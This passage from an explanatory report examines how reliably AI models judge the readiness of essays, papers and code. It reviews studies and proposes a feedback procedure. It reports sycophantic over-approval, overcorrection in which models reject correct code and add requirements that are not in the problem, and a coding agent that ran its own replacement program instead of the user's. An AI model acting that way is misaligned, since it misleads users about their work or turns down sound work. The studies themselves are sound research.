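Asking the AI to "be harsh" on the bus essay could lower the score without identifying the problem. A rule such as "give no credit unless the essay answers every objection" would deny credit for two well-supported paragraphs. A more useful demanding instruction is "check whether the essay answers the strongest objection, and quote the answer," because it sets a specific standard and still lets the AI credit what works.

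When a teacher has many graded examples, training a model on them can work better than stricter wording. Habibullah and colleagues further trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. The models then graded new students' work about as reliably as a human grader or better, and harsh preambles changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. All the students came from one university, so a teacher elsewhere would need to retest the models before relying on them.

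### The same models at three universities

An AI grader's accuracy also depends on where the work comes from. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on part of their collection, then used the best one for each model at all three universities, changing only local details. The highest QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of any single model at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two.

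The combined AI mark was off by an average of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Cambridge had more marks in the 60s, where compression causes little error, but Corsi and colleagues estimate that the mix of marks accounts for only about 0.4 points of the 3.1-point gap. Even among assignments that humans had marked in the 60s, the average error was more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan as at Cambridge.

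GPT-5.4's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks at Cambridge, but only 0.34 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Manchester Metropolitan assignments may have been harder for AI to judge, or the human markers there may have been less consistent. The study had only one final mark per assignment, so it can't separate these explanations. Agreement between human markers can also vary considerably. Older studies of British university marking found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93, a range that includes the Cambridge figure but not the Manchester Metropolitan one.

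A department that wants to use AI grades therefore needs to test them on its own work, and again whenever the model changes. Rechecking can be quick. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five changes in severity. The smallest change, a 19-point drop on the 1,000-point scale, would have taken about 100 essays to detect.

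A person with one draft can't run such a test. If the AI gives the bus essay a 4 out of 6, neither the user nor the AI can tell whether the teacher would give it a 3 or a 5. If the user has a few essays that the same teacher has already graded, they can paste those in with the draft so the AI can compare the bus essay with them.

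## How far can an AI's verdict that a paper or program is ready be trusted?

People deciding whether to submit something often want a yes or a no instead of a grade. Such verdicts are easiest to check for research papers and computer programs, because they can be compared with an outside result, which is whether a conference accepts the paper or whether the program meets its specification.

### Why good ranking doesn't make a good verdict

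The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and decisions, even for papers it rejects. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) took 300 papers submitted for 2026, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which are harder to get. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper without seeing the decision.

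The models scored papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two. A 4 meant the paper was marginally below the acceptance threshold, and a 6 meant it was marginally above. The table shows the median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

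All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters. The human scores did, but they had an advantage in this comparison because they were used in deciding which papers got talks. The study's printed test statistics don't fit its sample sizes, so the medians are the safer evidence.

Gemini ranked the papers in roughly the right order but scored them too high. It gave at least half of the rejected papers a 6 or more, and it gave 16 of them an 8, which the scale defines as a good paper to accept. A typical rejected paper got a 6, so that score from Gemini doesn't show that a paper is ready.

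AUROC, which Vennemeyer and colleagues used to test SyPr, depends only on ranking, so it can't detect this problem. Suppose a model gives three accepted papers an 8 and three rejected papers a 6. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 6 it accepts all six papers. If every score were two points lower, every verdict would be correct, and if every score were four points lower, the model would reject all six. The AUROC would still be 1 in both cases.

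The same model can also be lenient in one test and severe in another. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate ICLR papers and decide whether to accept them. Both models ranked the papers fairly well, but GPT-5.5 rejected far too many, and Gemini also tended to reject too many. The two studies used different papers, prompts and rating scales, so it isn't clear what made Gemini stricter in this one.

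Prompting the AI to be more critical didn't reliably make its decisions more accurate. Moving the pass mark generally helped, but to find where to set it, Konan and colleagues needed a sample of papers with known decisions, which an author with one paper doesn't have.

Some older models could hardly rank papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. People had submitted all of those reviews, some with help from AI, so the researchers also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, review several hundred of the papers on its own. Its ratings of the ICLR papers averaged between 6 and 7 almost regardless of what human reviewers had thought of them. This extreme score compression put even the weakest papers above the acceptance threshold.

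Reviewers whose vocabulary suggested they had used AI rated papers better than GPT-4o alone. They rated the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, and good papers about the same. They may have corrected the AI's rating, or used the AI only to write up a judgement they had already made.

GPT-4o became stricter when Sharma and colleagues changed its task, giving it the existing reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asking for the final decisions. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). The conference had also accepted all 44 of those papers, but GPT-4o rejected 63 others that got in. It also had human reviews to work from, which wouldn't be available for an unsubmitted paper.

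### How predictable is acceptance?

Part of the error in these verdicts comes from inconsistency in the conferences' own decisions. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

Konan and colleagues used these experiments to estimate how well any judge could do. Let p be the chance that a committee accepts a particular paper. On average p was 0.26, and the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. They disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which has probability 2p(1 − p), so:

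average of p² = 0.26 − 0.23 / 2 = 0.145

The chance that both committees accept the same paper is 0.145, and the chance that either one accepts it on its own is 0.26. If one committee has accepted a paper, the chance that the other does too is therefore 0.145 / 0.26, or about 56%.

Assuming a particular spread of p across papers, they roughly estimate that even a judge who knew every paper's p would correctly predict only about 80% of decisions on a test where half the papers were accepted. Their own model, which they trained on past decisions and which reads images of the pages, was 68% accurate on ICLR papers, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The best general-purpose model scored 2.7 points lower.

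General-purpose models reliably identified only the papers that human reviewers had rated lowest. Every model's accuracy was close to chance on papers with middling ratings.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), since updated with 2026 models, reports a higher figure. GPT-5.5 matched ICLR's decision on 80 of 100 papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 78 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 66. But the rejected papers in this test had official scores from 1 to 4 and the accepted ones from 6 to 9, so the test left out borderline papers, which are the hardest to judge. An AI's verdict is least reliable on those papers, and their authors have the most reason to ask for one.

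A paper can be ready to submit and still be rejected in favor of others, just as a newspaper can turn down a good essay on free buses because it printed one last week. So an AI that predicts rejection hasn't necessarily found anything for the author to fix.

### What a favourable review can miss

A review that finds no errors can be trusted only as far as the reviewer is able to find them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a typo or a slightly misquoted number, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

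Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A much longer prompt with detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Other AI models decided which errors each review had caught, and the researchers checked those decisions against a person's for only one paper.

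Suppose half of all papers contain one such error, and a reviewer never raises a false alarm. If its review mentions no error, the chance that the paper still contains one is:

share of errors missed / (share of errors missed + 1)

For GPT-5.5 that is 0.395 / 1.395, or 28%. For Gemini with the short prompt it is 47%, barely below the author's initial 50%. If the two reviews sounded equally confident, the author couldn't tell which was more informative.

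Errors in citations were the hardest to find. With the short prompt, each of the three models caught at most about 22% of them in the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own reviewer, which must fetch and read the cited papers, and it caught 46.7%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the ordinary models had already learned that literature in training.

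Some problems can't be detected from the text alone. In the *LLM-REVal* study, an AI system wrote papers on the same topics as human-written ones, but predicted the results instead of running the experiments. Li and colleagues capped the predicted gains at those in the matching human papers. The three AI reviewers accepted between 56% and 71% of the AI-written papers, compared with 47% to 49% of the human-written ones. No paper with invented results is ready to publish, but a reviewer that sees only the paper can't know that the experiments were never run.

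Li and colleagues also had an AI revise rejected papers in response to the reviews. The average score GPT-5.5 gave the human-written papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29. Of the complaints that appeared in the first reviews but not the second, rewriting couldn't have fixed 56, such as requests for new comparisons. The revisions had dealt with only 81 of the other 174.

An AI may stop mentioning a problem the author hasn't solved because it picked different problems the second time. If the AI doesn't mention cost in its second review of the bus essay, the user should still check whether the cost paragraph answers the earlier objection.

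Better prose can have a similar effect. When an AI polished 40% of the text in a set of human-written papers without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The pass mark was 6, so a paper just below it could have passed without any new evidence.

### Sound work that AI reviewers send back

AI reviewers can also be too reluctant to approve sound work. For *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) wrote ten short descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and ten matching versions with the flaw corrected. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review the descriptions and collected 4,200 responses.

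The models approved a flawed description in only 3 of 2,100 responses. But Anthropic's model recommended major revision in 14.5% of responses to the sound descriptions, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. Both figures were substantially higher for the companies' consumer chat products. There were only ten sound descriptions, so the exact percentages could easily change, but the gap between the companies remained when the researchers left out the descriptions the models criticised most.

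These models were much better at noticing flaws than the reviewers in the planted-error study, probably because one major flaw in a short description is easier to spot than a subtle error in a full paper. An AI can therefore demand changes to a sound method and overlook a wrong number in the same paper.

Experts see a related problem with severity in full AI reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and made 260 comments about the reviews' weaknesses. In 54 comments they said the AI didn't know what the field considers normal, in 46 that its demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and in another 37 that it called something missing when it was in the paper.

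The AI's technical points were usually correct by a general standard. For example, a larger sample would improve most studies, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether the current one is large enough.

### Judges that approve almost everything

AI verdicts on code have also erred in both directions. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in 14 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged comments on programs, not the programs themselves. The same 14 models had written the comments to help students fix 366 faulty attempts at school programming assignments.

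For example, a comment might tell a student that their loop stops one item too early. A judge then had to decide whether that was true and whether the suggested fix would work. Human experts had checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid because they were wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy hid the problem because so few comments were invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right this often:

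0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 0.91

That sounds good, but a program that approved every comment without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time.

Of all the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Some of its gain came from rejecting more comments overall, including good ones.

A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which discards a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. The idea is that a few objections mean more than many approvals when the judges approve almost everything. The veto still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments, but it rejected only 30.9% of the invalid ones.

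If each judge had rejected a random quarter of the invalid comments, independently of the others, seven or more of the 14 would have rejected the same comment only about 4% of the time. The majority vote rejected almost five times that share. The judges must therefore have tended to catch the same mistakes and miss the same ones, and a veto can't help with a mistake that almost none of them notice.

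*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding judges to juries of other models improved accuracy little because the judges' errors weren't independent.

### When the answer key is wrong

Models had the opposite problem when they judged whole programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked them to say, without running the function, whether it met the requirement. Each requirement had one function labelled correct and one labelled buggy.

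The models that Jin and Chen tested often rejected functions labelled correct, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the rejection and fix the code. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% when it was asked only for a verdict to 73.2% when it was also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen called this overcorrection. In nearly half of the explanations for these rejections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, and in 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the problem.

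*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag reused the original programs and prompts, added Java versions of some problems, and checked whether the labels were right. The table shows the average share of "correct" programs that the models rejected.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
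|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, labels also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same labels, so labels can't explain the drop between them. The newer models were probably better reviewers, although the settings also changed. Correcting the labels accounts for most of the remaining drop. With the corrected labels, the models accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix.

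The labels were wrong in several ways. One of the three collections of problems included tests that defined their checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The same collection listed 533 pairs of programs but had only 91 different requirements, so one program wrongly labeled correct could count against a reviewer several times.

Some supposedly correct programs were wrong. One was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The example in its requirement gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), which isn't divisible by 5. The program also returned 6 for an input of 7, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program was right, but the original scoring counted it as a false rejection.

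Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed the stronger tests. But the search concentrated on programs the models had rejected, so programs they accepted may have undetected defects, and the corrected rates may make the models look slightly better than they are. Many of the defects appeared only with extreme inputs, such as very large numbers. If programs with only such defects still count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

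These results are compatible with the agreeableness study. The models in that study were older, and they had to judge open-ended comments instead of comparing a short function with a written requirement. Many of the buggy functions here contained a planted defect, which may be easier to find than the faults in someone's own unfinished work. The problems have also been public for years, so the models tested on them may have seen correct solutions during training.

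### What happened to correct code that models tried to fix

A false rejection does more damage if the user accepts the proposed fix. Farrag's models proposed 406 checkable fixes for programs they had rejected but that had passed the stronger tests. Of these fixes, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. After Farrag removed the programs that later proved defective, 121 fixes remained, and 28.9% of them broke working code. That figure comes from only 57 programs, and its 95% confidence interval is 14% to 44%.

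Fixes did much better when the model had correctly rejected a buggy program, passing the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most demanding sets of tests. Asking for a fix is therefore useful when a program is buggy, but the user should test both versions on the same input before replacing the original.

Letting an AI run code doesn't ensure that it will make this comparison. In a separate test, Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run the programs it was reviewing. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the 143 that had passed the stronger tests, though some of those may have had real defects. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. A successful run of the agent's version didn't show that the original was broken.

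### How often is a "ready" verdict right?

Even if a judge's error rates are known, they don't give the chance that a particular "ready" verdict is right. That also depends on how much of the work it sees is ready. Let r be the share that is ready, a the share of ready work that the judge passes, and b the share of unready work that it rejects. Then:

chance that a "ready" verdict is right = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b))

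The feedback judges pass 96% of ready drafts (a = 0.96) but reject only 25% of unready ones (b = 0.25). If 50 out of 100 drafts are ready, a judge with these rates passes, on average, 48 of them and 37.5 of the unready ones, so 48 of its 85.5 "ready" verdicts are right, or 56%. If only 20 drafts are ready, it passes 19.2 of them and 60 of the other 80, so only 24% of its "ready" verdicts are right.

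The rates from Farrag's explain-and-fix reviews give a very different answer. Those models passed 94.1% of correct programs and rejected 99.2% of buggy ones.

| Share of work that is ready | "Ready" is right, using the feedback judges' rates | "Ready" is right, using the code reviewers' rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 24% | 97% |
| 5% | 6% | 86% |

The table is an illustration, because one study tested whether comments were valid, the other tested whether short functions met a requirement, and neither measured readiness. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for essays. The table shows how much the reliability of a "ready" verdict depends on those rates and on the share of work that is ready.

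Early drafts need stronger evidence because few of them are ready. A "ready" verdict multiplies the odds that the work is ready by a / (1 − b), which is about 1.3 for the feedback judges and 118 for the code reviewers. To be 90% sure, a user needs odds of 9 to 1. If half of similar drafts are ready, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the verdict has to multiply them by 9. If a fifth are ready, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the multiplier has to be 36. If one in 20 is ready, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the multiplier has to be 171, which is higher than the code reviewers' 118.

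The calculation assumes that the judge's rates stay the same as drafts improve, but they may not. The first version of the bus essay has a bracketed note in place of the cost paragraph, so almost any judge could see that it is unfinished. A later version with a weak cost paragraph would be harder to reject correctly. The judge may therefore make fewer mistakes on early drafts, which would offset some of the difference.

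Asking repeatedly adds another risk, because users tend to stop when they get a yes. Suppose a user submits ten versions, none of them ready, and the judge's errors are independent. With the code reviewers' false acceptance rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8%. With the feedback judges' rate of 75%, the chance is 94% after two versions. A "ready" on the seventh version is weaker evidence if that version barely differs from the sixth, which the judge rejected.

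### Passing the tests is not the same as being ready to merge

Someone on a software project has to decide whether to merge code into the shared codebase. That decision usually depends on more than whether the code meets its specification, because other people will have to read it and build on it.

In research published in March 2026, four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Each change was meant to fix a real problem reported to one of the projects, and most had passed the automated tests for that problem. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

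The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. Maintainers disagree with one another and standards change over time, so accepted work doesn't always pass a second review. The researchers therefore treated 68% as the highest rate an AI could be expected to reach. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34 / 68, or 50%.

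After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rest didn't solve the reported problem or broke something elsewhere in the project, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and newer models may write code that is easier to merge. The result therefore shows that passing a test was poor evidence that the code was ready, but not that AI can't produce code that is ready to merge.

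The gap also limits what we can conclude about code from the earlier calculation, because a program can meet its specification and still not be ready to merge. Suppose a fifth of programs meet their specification, so that 97% of the programs an AI approves do meet it. If maintainers would merge only half of the programs that meet the specification, the chance that an approved program is ready to merge is about 0.97 × 0.5, or a little under half.

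*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For a routine change that only added tests, 79.5% said they probably would if a person had written it, and 61.5% if an AI had. Reviewers were more reluctant to accept AI-written code for every type of change in the survey.

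## How should an AI say how ready a piece of work is?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both cover honesty with users. Programmers have conventions for telling a colleague whether a change is ready. Combined with research on feedback and grading, these descriptions and conventions suggest a procedure an AI could follow, though neither settles how to judge a half-finished essay.

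### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the model should act as a "firm sounding board" for users' work, not "a sponge that doles out praise". The facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model mustn't tell even white lies. In one example, Mike and Maria hand in the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and the model has to give them the same score.

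Another example comes close to a judgement of readiness, and the model's verdict depends on how the text will be used. A user shares a one-sentence definition of the American electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". In the reply OpenAI approves, the model says the definition is accurate and probably good as a quick explanation, lists what a fuller one could include, and asks what the user thinks is missing.

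A third example is less convincing. A user asks about a haiku on fast food in a hotel room, and the poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. OpenAI rejects a reply that only praises the poem. But the approved reply is also mostly praise, and it mentions the syllables only in passing, after suggesting a sensory detail. A user who wanted to enter a traditional haiku contest could easily miss the comment about syllables, which would matter most to them.

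Neither example shows finished work. OpenAI labels "I wouldn't change a thing" a sycophantic reply about the definition, which is fair when the user has asked what's wrong with it. But a model that learned never to say it would have trouble telling anyone that their work was finished.

OpenAI has updated the Spec since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure based on five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they'd like to hear it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.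 Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest in a tactful way, and it counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. By that standard, "This has real potential" is dishonest if the AI has concluded that the essay isn't ready and uses the phrase to avoid saying so. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, observes that many good people tell white lies more freely than the constitution allows. But an AI that habitually exaggerates could mislead everyone who shows it a draft, whereas a friend who exaggerates about one essay misleads one person.

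Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that models follow it. The Spec already covered sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, OpenAI trains its models on the Spec but also, probably indirectly, on user feedback.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure how often OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations cover 225 points, with an average of fewer than three conversations per point, so these figures are weak evidence about feedback on drafts in particular. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models don't fully follow the Spec.

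### What code reviewers already do

On GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, a proposed change is called a pull request. An author who wants early comments can open it as a draft, and GitHub won't let anyone merge it until the author marks it as ready for review. Reviewers can therefore tell whether the author wants advice or a decision.

Reviewers also separate blocking comments, which the author must resolve before merging, from non-blocking ones, which the author may ignore. Many mark minor points with "nit" (short for nitpick). Abseil's *Critique*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, describes how reviewers in Google's own tool can approve a change and still attach comments to address, so a suggestion doesn't imply that the work isn't ready. An AI that always finds something to improve could use the same distinction to give a clear verdict.

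Google's published code review standard, in the copy that Slab hosts, also has reviewers generally approve a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if the change isn't perfect. The blog gu-log (2026) points out that Google archived these guidelines in November 2025, but argues that the advice still holds.

This standard compares the codebase with the change to the codebase without it, so although it rewards improvement, it is not the "weak yardstick" that Clinton and Hattie warned about. A reviewer should reject a change that would leave the codebase worse, even if the change got better through six rounds of review. Reviewers can also turn down a well-designed feature because they don't want it in their system. And they have to watch for small compromises, because many of them can gradually make a codebase worse.

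The standard suits code partly because programmers can fix a small flaw in the next change, but someone who sends an essay to a newspaper usually gets one attempt. An AI should therefore treat more problems as blocking when the next step is hard to undo.

Google also divides approval among several roles, and one person may fill more than one. Any engineer can say that a change looks good, but according to Abseil, it also needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone qualified to judge whether it follows the programming language's conventions. Like the first engineer, an AI reading the bus essay can say that it found nothing wrong, but the newspaper's editor still decides whether to print it.

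### A proposed procedure

Studies support some steps of the procedure proposed below, but nobody has tested it as a whole. A "blocking problem" here is one that would make the work fail at its next step.

1. Establish the intended use and the stage. The use sets the standard, while the stage helps decide which comments come first. If the user hasn't mentioned them, the AI can state an assumption or ask.
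2. Fix the criteria for the finished piece before judging the draft. An AI that chooses its criteria afterwards can always find one that the draft fails. If the user has a rubric or some graded examples, it should use those. It should also keep the same criteria for the next version, or explain why they've changed.
3. Judge the present text against each criterion, using quotations or test results. A quotation lets the user check the judgement. With code, the AI should run the user's program, unlike the agent in Farrag's study that usually ran its own replacement.
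4. State whether the work is ready for the named use, and how certain that is. If the answer has changed since the last version, the AI should point to what changed in the text.
5. Put the problems that matter at this stage first. In an outline these usually concern the argument, and in a final version they may be wrong figures or a missed word limit. A flaw that would sink the whole piece comes first at any stage.
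6. Acknowledge effort separately and specifically. The AI can name something the work achieved, such as a new piece of evidence. If it can't see what the effort changed, it can ask.
7. Say plainly when no blocking problem remains. The AI should label any other suggestions as optional or leave them out.

The fourth step needs care because an AI rarely knows its own error rates for the kind of work it is judging, and without them a figure such as "90% ready" has no basis. It can instead say what it checked and what it couldn't. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI similarly preferred phrases like "I think" to percentages unless the user asks for numbers, and wanted models to mention uncertainty whenever it would affect what the user does. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

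A reply doesn't need seven parts. The AI can do the first three steps without describing them, and sometimes "Yes, send it" is a complete answer.

### One essay at three stages

Suppose the user with the bus essay wants to send it to a newspaper that takes opinion pieces of up to 600 words. The AI settles on four criteria: a clear proposal, reasons with evidence, a reply to the objection about cost, and clear prose within the limit. The user then asks the AI to judge the essay at three stages.

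The outline has five lines, including "Deal with cost here". In the second draft, the user has added figures on missed appointments at a local clinic and the sentence "The city can easily afford this." The submission has a full paragraph on cost, in which the user explains that fares bring in $4 million a year and that an extra $80 on each of the city's 50,000 parking permits would raise about the same amount. The user has attached the relevant page of the city budget.

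| Criterion | Outline | Second draft | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear proposal | Met: "The city should stop charging bus fares" | Met | Met |
| Reasons with evidence | Two reasons, no evidence yet | Partly met: clinic figures support the first reason, but nothing supports "fewer people would drive" | Met: a survey of drivers supports the second reason |
| Reply on cost | Missing: "Deal with cost here" | Not met: "The city can easily afford this" | Met: gives the fare income and a way to replace it |
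| Clear prose, up to 600 words | No prose to judge yet | Clear, but 740 words | Clear, and 590 words |
| Ready for the newspaper? | No | No | Yes |

When the user asks whether the outline is ready to write up, the AI could reply:

> Before you write this up, I'd find out how much the fares bring in and what could replace that money. The whole argument depends on the cost, and the outline only has "Deal with cost here". If nothing could replace the money, you might argue for cheaper fares for people on low incomes instead. The proposal is clear, and each of your two reasons is worth a paragraph. I wouldn't worry about wording yet.

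With the second draft, the user mentions having worked on it all weekend and asks whether to send it:

> It isn't ready for the newspaper, because it doesn't answer the objection about cost. "The city can easily afford this" gives no figure, and an editor will probably notice. The draft needs to include how much the fares bring in, where the city could find that money, and some evidence that people would drive less. It's ready to show to a friend who knows about transport, who may be able to help with both the cost and the evidence. The clinic figures you added this weekend make your first reason much stronger. The draft is 140 words too long, but I'd wait to cut it until you've written the cost paragraph.

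For the submission, the answer changes:

> Yes, it's ready to send. You've answered the cost objection, and the $4 million matches the budget page you attached. I haven't seen the survey of drivers, so it's worth checking that you've quoted it correctly. The editor may still say no for reasons I can't know about, such as having just printed something similar. Your last two sentences repeat the opening, so you could cut them, but you don't have to.

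The AI could also have objected that some drivers may give up their permits when the price rises. If 5% did, the extra charge would raise $3.8 million (47,500 × $80), which is still "about the same" for an opinion piece. If half did, it would raise only $2 million, and the essay's answer on cost would fail. Whether the objection is blocking depends on which is more likely. Since there is no sign that half the drivers would give up their permits, the AI can reasonably call the essay ready.

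These are the kinds of reply the procedure should prevent:

| Version | Flattering reply | Needlessly harsh reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | "What a powerful idea! You're ready to write this." | "This is five lines with no evidence. It's nowhere near publishable." |
| Second draft | "This is so persuasive, and your hard work really shows. Send it!" | "The argument fails. I found 23 problems, starting with a comma in the second line." |
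| Submission | "This is brilliant. Any editor would be lucky to print it." | "It's better, but you should also compare ten other cities, interview a bus driver and discuss trams." |

The flattering reply to the second draft does the most damage, because the user would send an essay that has no answer on cost. The flattering reply to the submission is correct, but the user can't tell, because they heard much the same about the previous version.

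The harsh reply to the outline is accurate, but it judges five lines as if they were meant for publication. It also doesn't mention that cost could make the argument fail. The harsh reply to the submission lists additions that might improve a longer article, but this one doesn't need them and has only ten words left, too few to fit them in.

### Objections

Beginners may give up when an AI tells them that their work isn't ready. Kluger and DeNisi found that discouraging feedback slightly lowered performance on average, so this worry is reasonable. Under the procedure, the AI limits the risk by raising only a few problems at a time and naming a more immediate use that the draft is ready for. It can often do this truthfully, even for a beginner's draft. The AI can also add the assurance used in wise feedback, although the evidence that this helps comes from small experiments.

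Some beginners will still feel discouraged. But telling them an essay is ready when it isn't may only postpone the disappointment until an editor rejects it, probably without explaining why. Other beginners may have no next step in mind. Someone who writes poems for pleasure doesn't need to be told whether they're ready, and the AI shouldn't judge them as if they were entering a competition.

Other users may want only encouragement. The new Model Spec covers this problem more generally in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI wants its model to consider how the user might respond to information they've overlooked, raise it where appropriate, and leave the decision to them. It doesn't want the model to aim for "immediate approval" or decide privately what someone "really" wants.

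If the user says "Just tell me what's good about it", the AI can describe the clinic figures and the clear proposal, if it makes clear that it is covering only the strengths. It might add, "I have one concern about cost, if you'd like to hear it before you send this." The user can decline. The AI can give fewer criticisms to someone who wants encouragement, but if they ask whether the essay is ready, it should still say no because the essay is missing a paragraph it needs.

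People often paste in a text and ask "Is this good?" without saying what stage it's at or what it's for. An AI that always replied with a question would be tiresome. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI generally preferred that the AI state an assumption and attempt an answer, unless a wrong guess would cause serious problems or the request was too unclear to answer. For the second draft of the bus essay, one sentence can cover the likely cases: "If you're showing this to a friend, go ahead, but it isn't ready for a newspaper." The AI should ask first when the possible uses call for completely different replies, such as when the text could be either a private letter to a landlord or evidence for a court.

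The last objection is that scores distract people from comments. The procedure doesn't require a score, and the table of criteria is for the AI's own use unless the user asks to see it.

### A test with the same texts and different labels

Researchers could check whether a model keeps these judgements apart by giving it the same essays with different descriptions. They might take 30 short essays and prepare two versions of each, one with a blocking problem and one without. The model would then see every version with each combination of:

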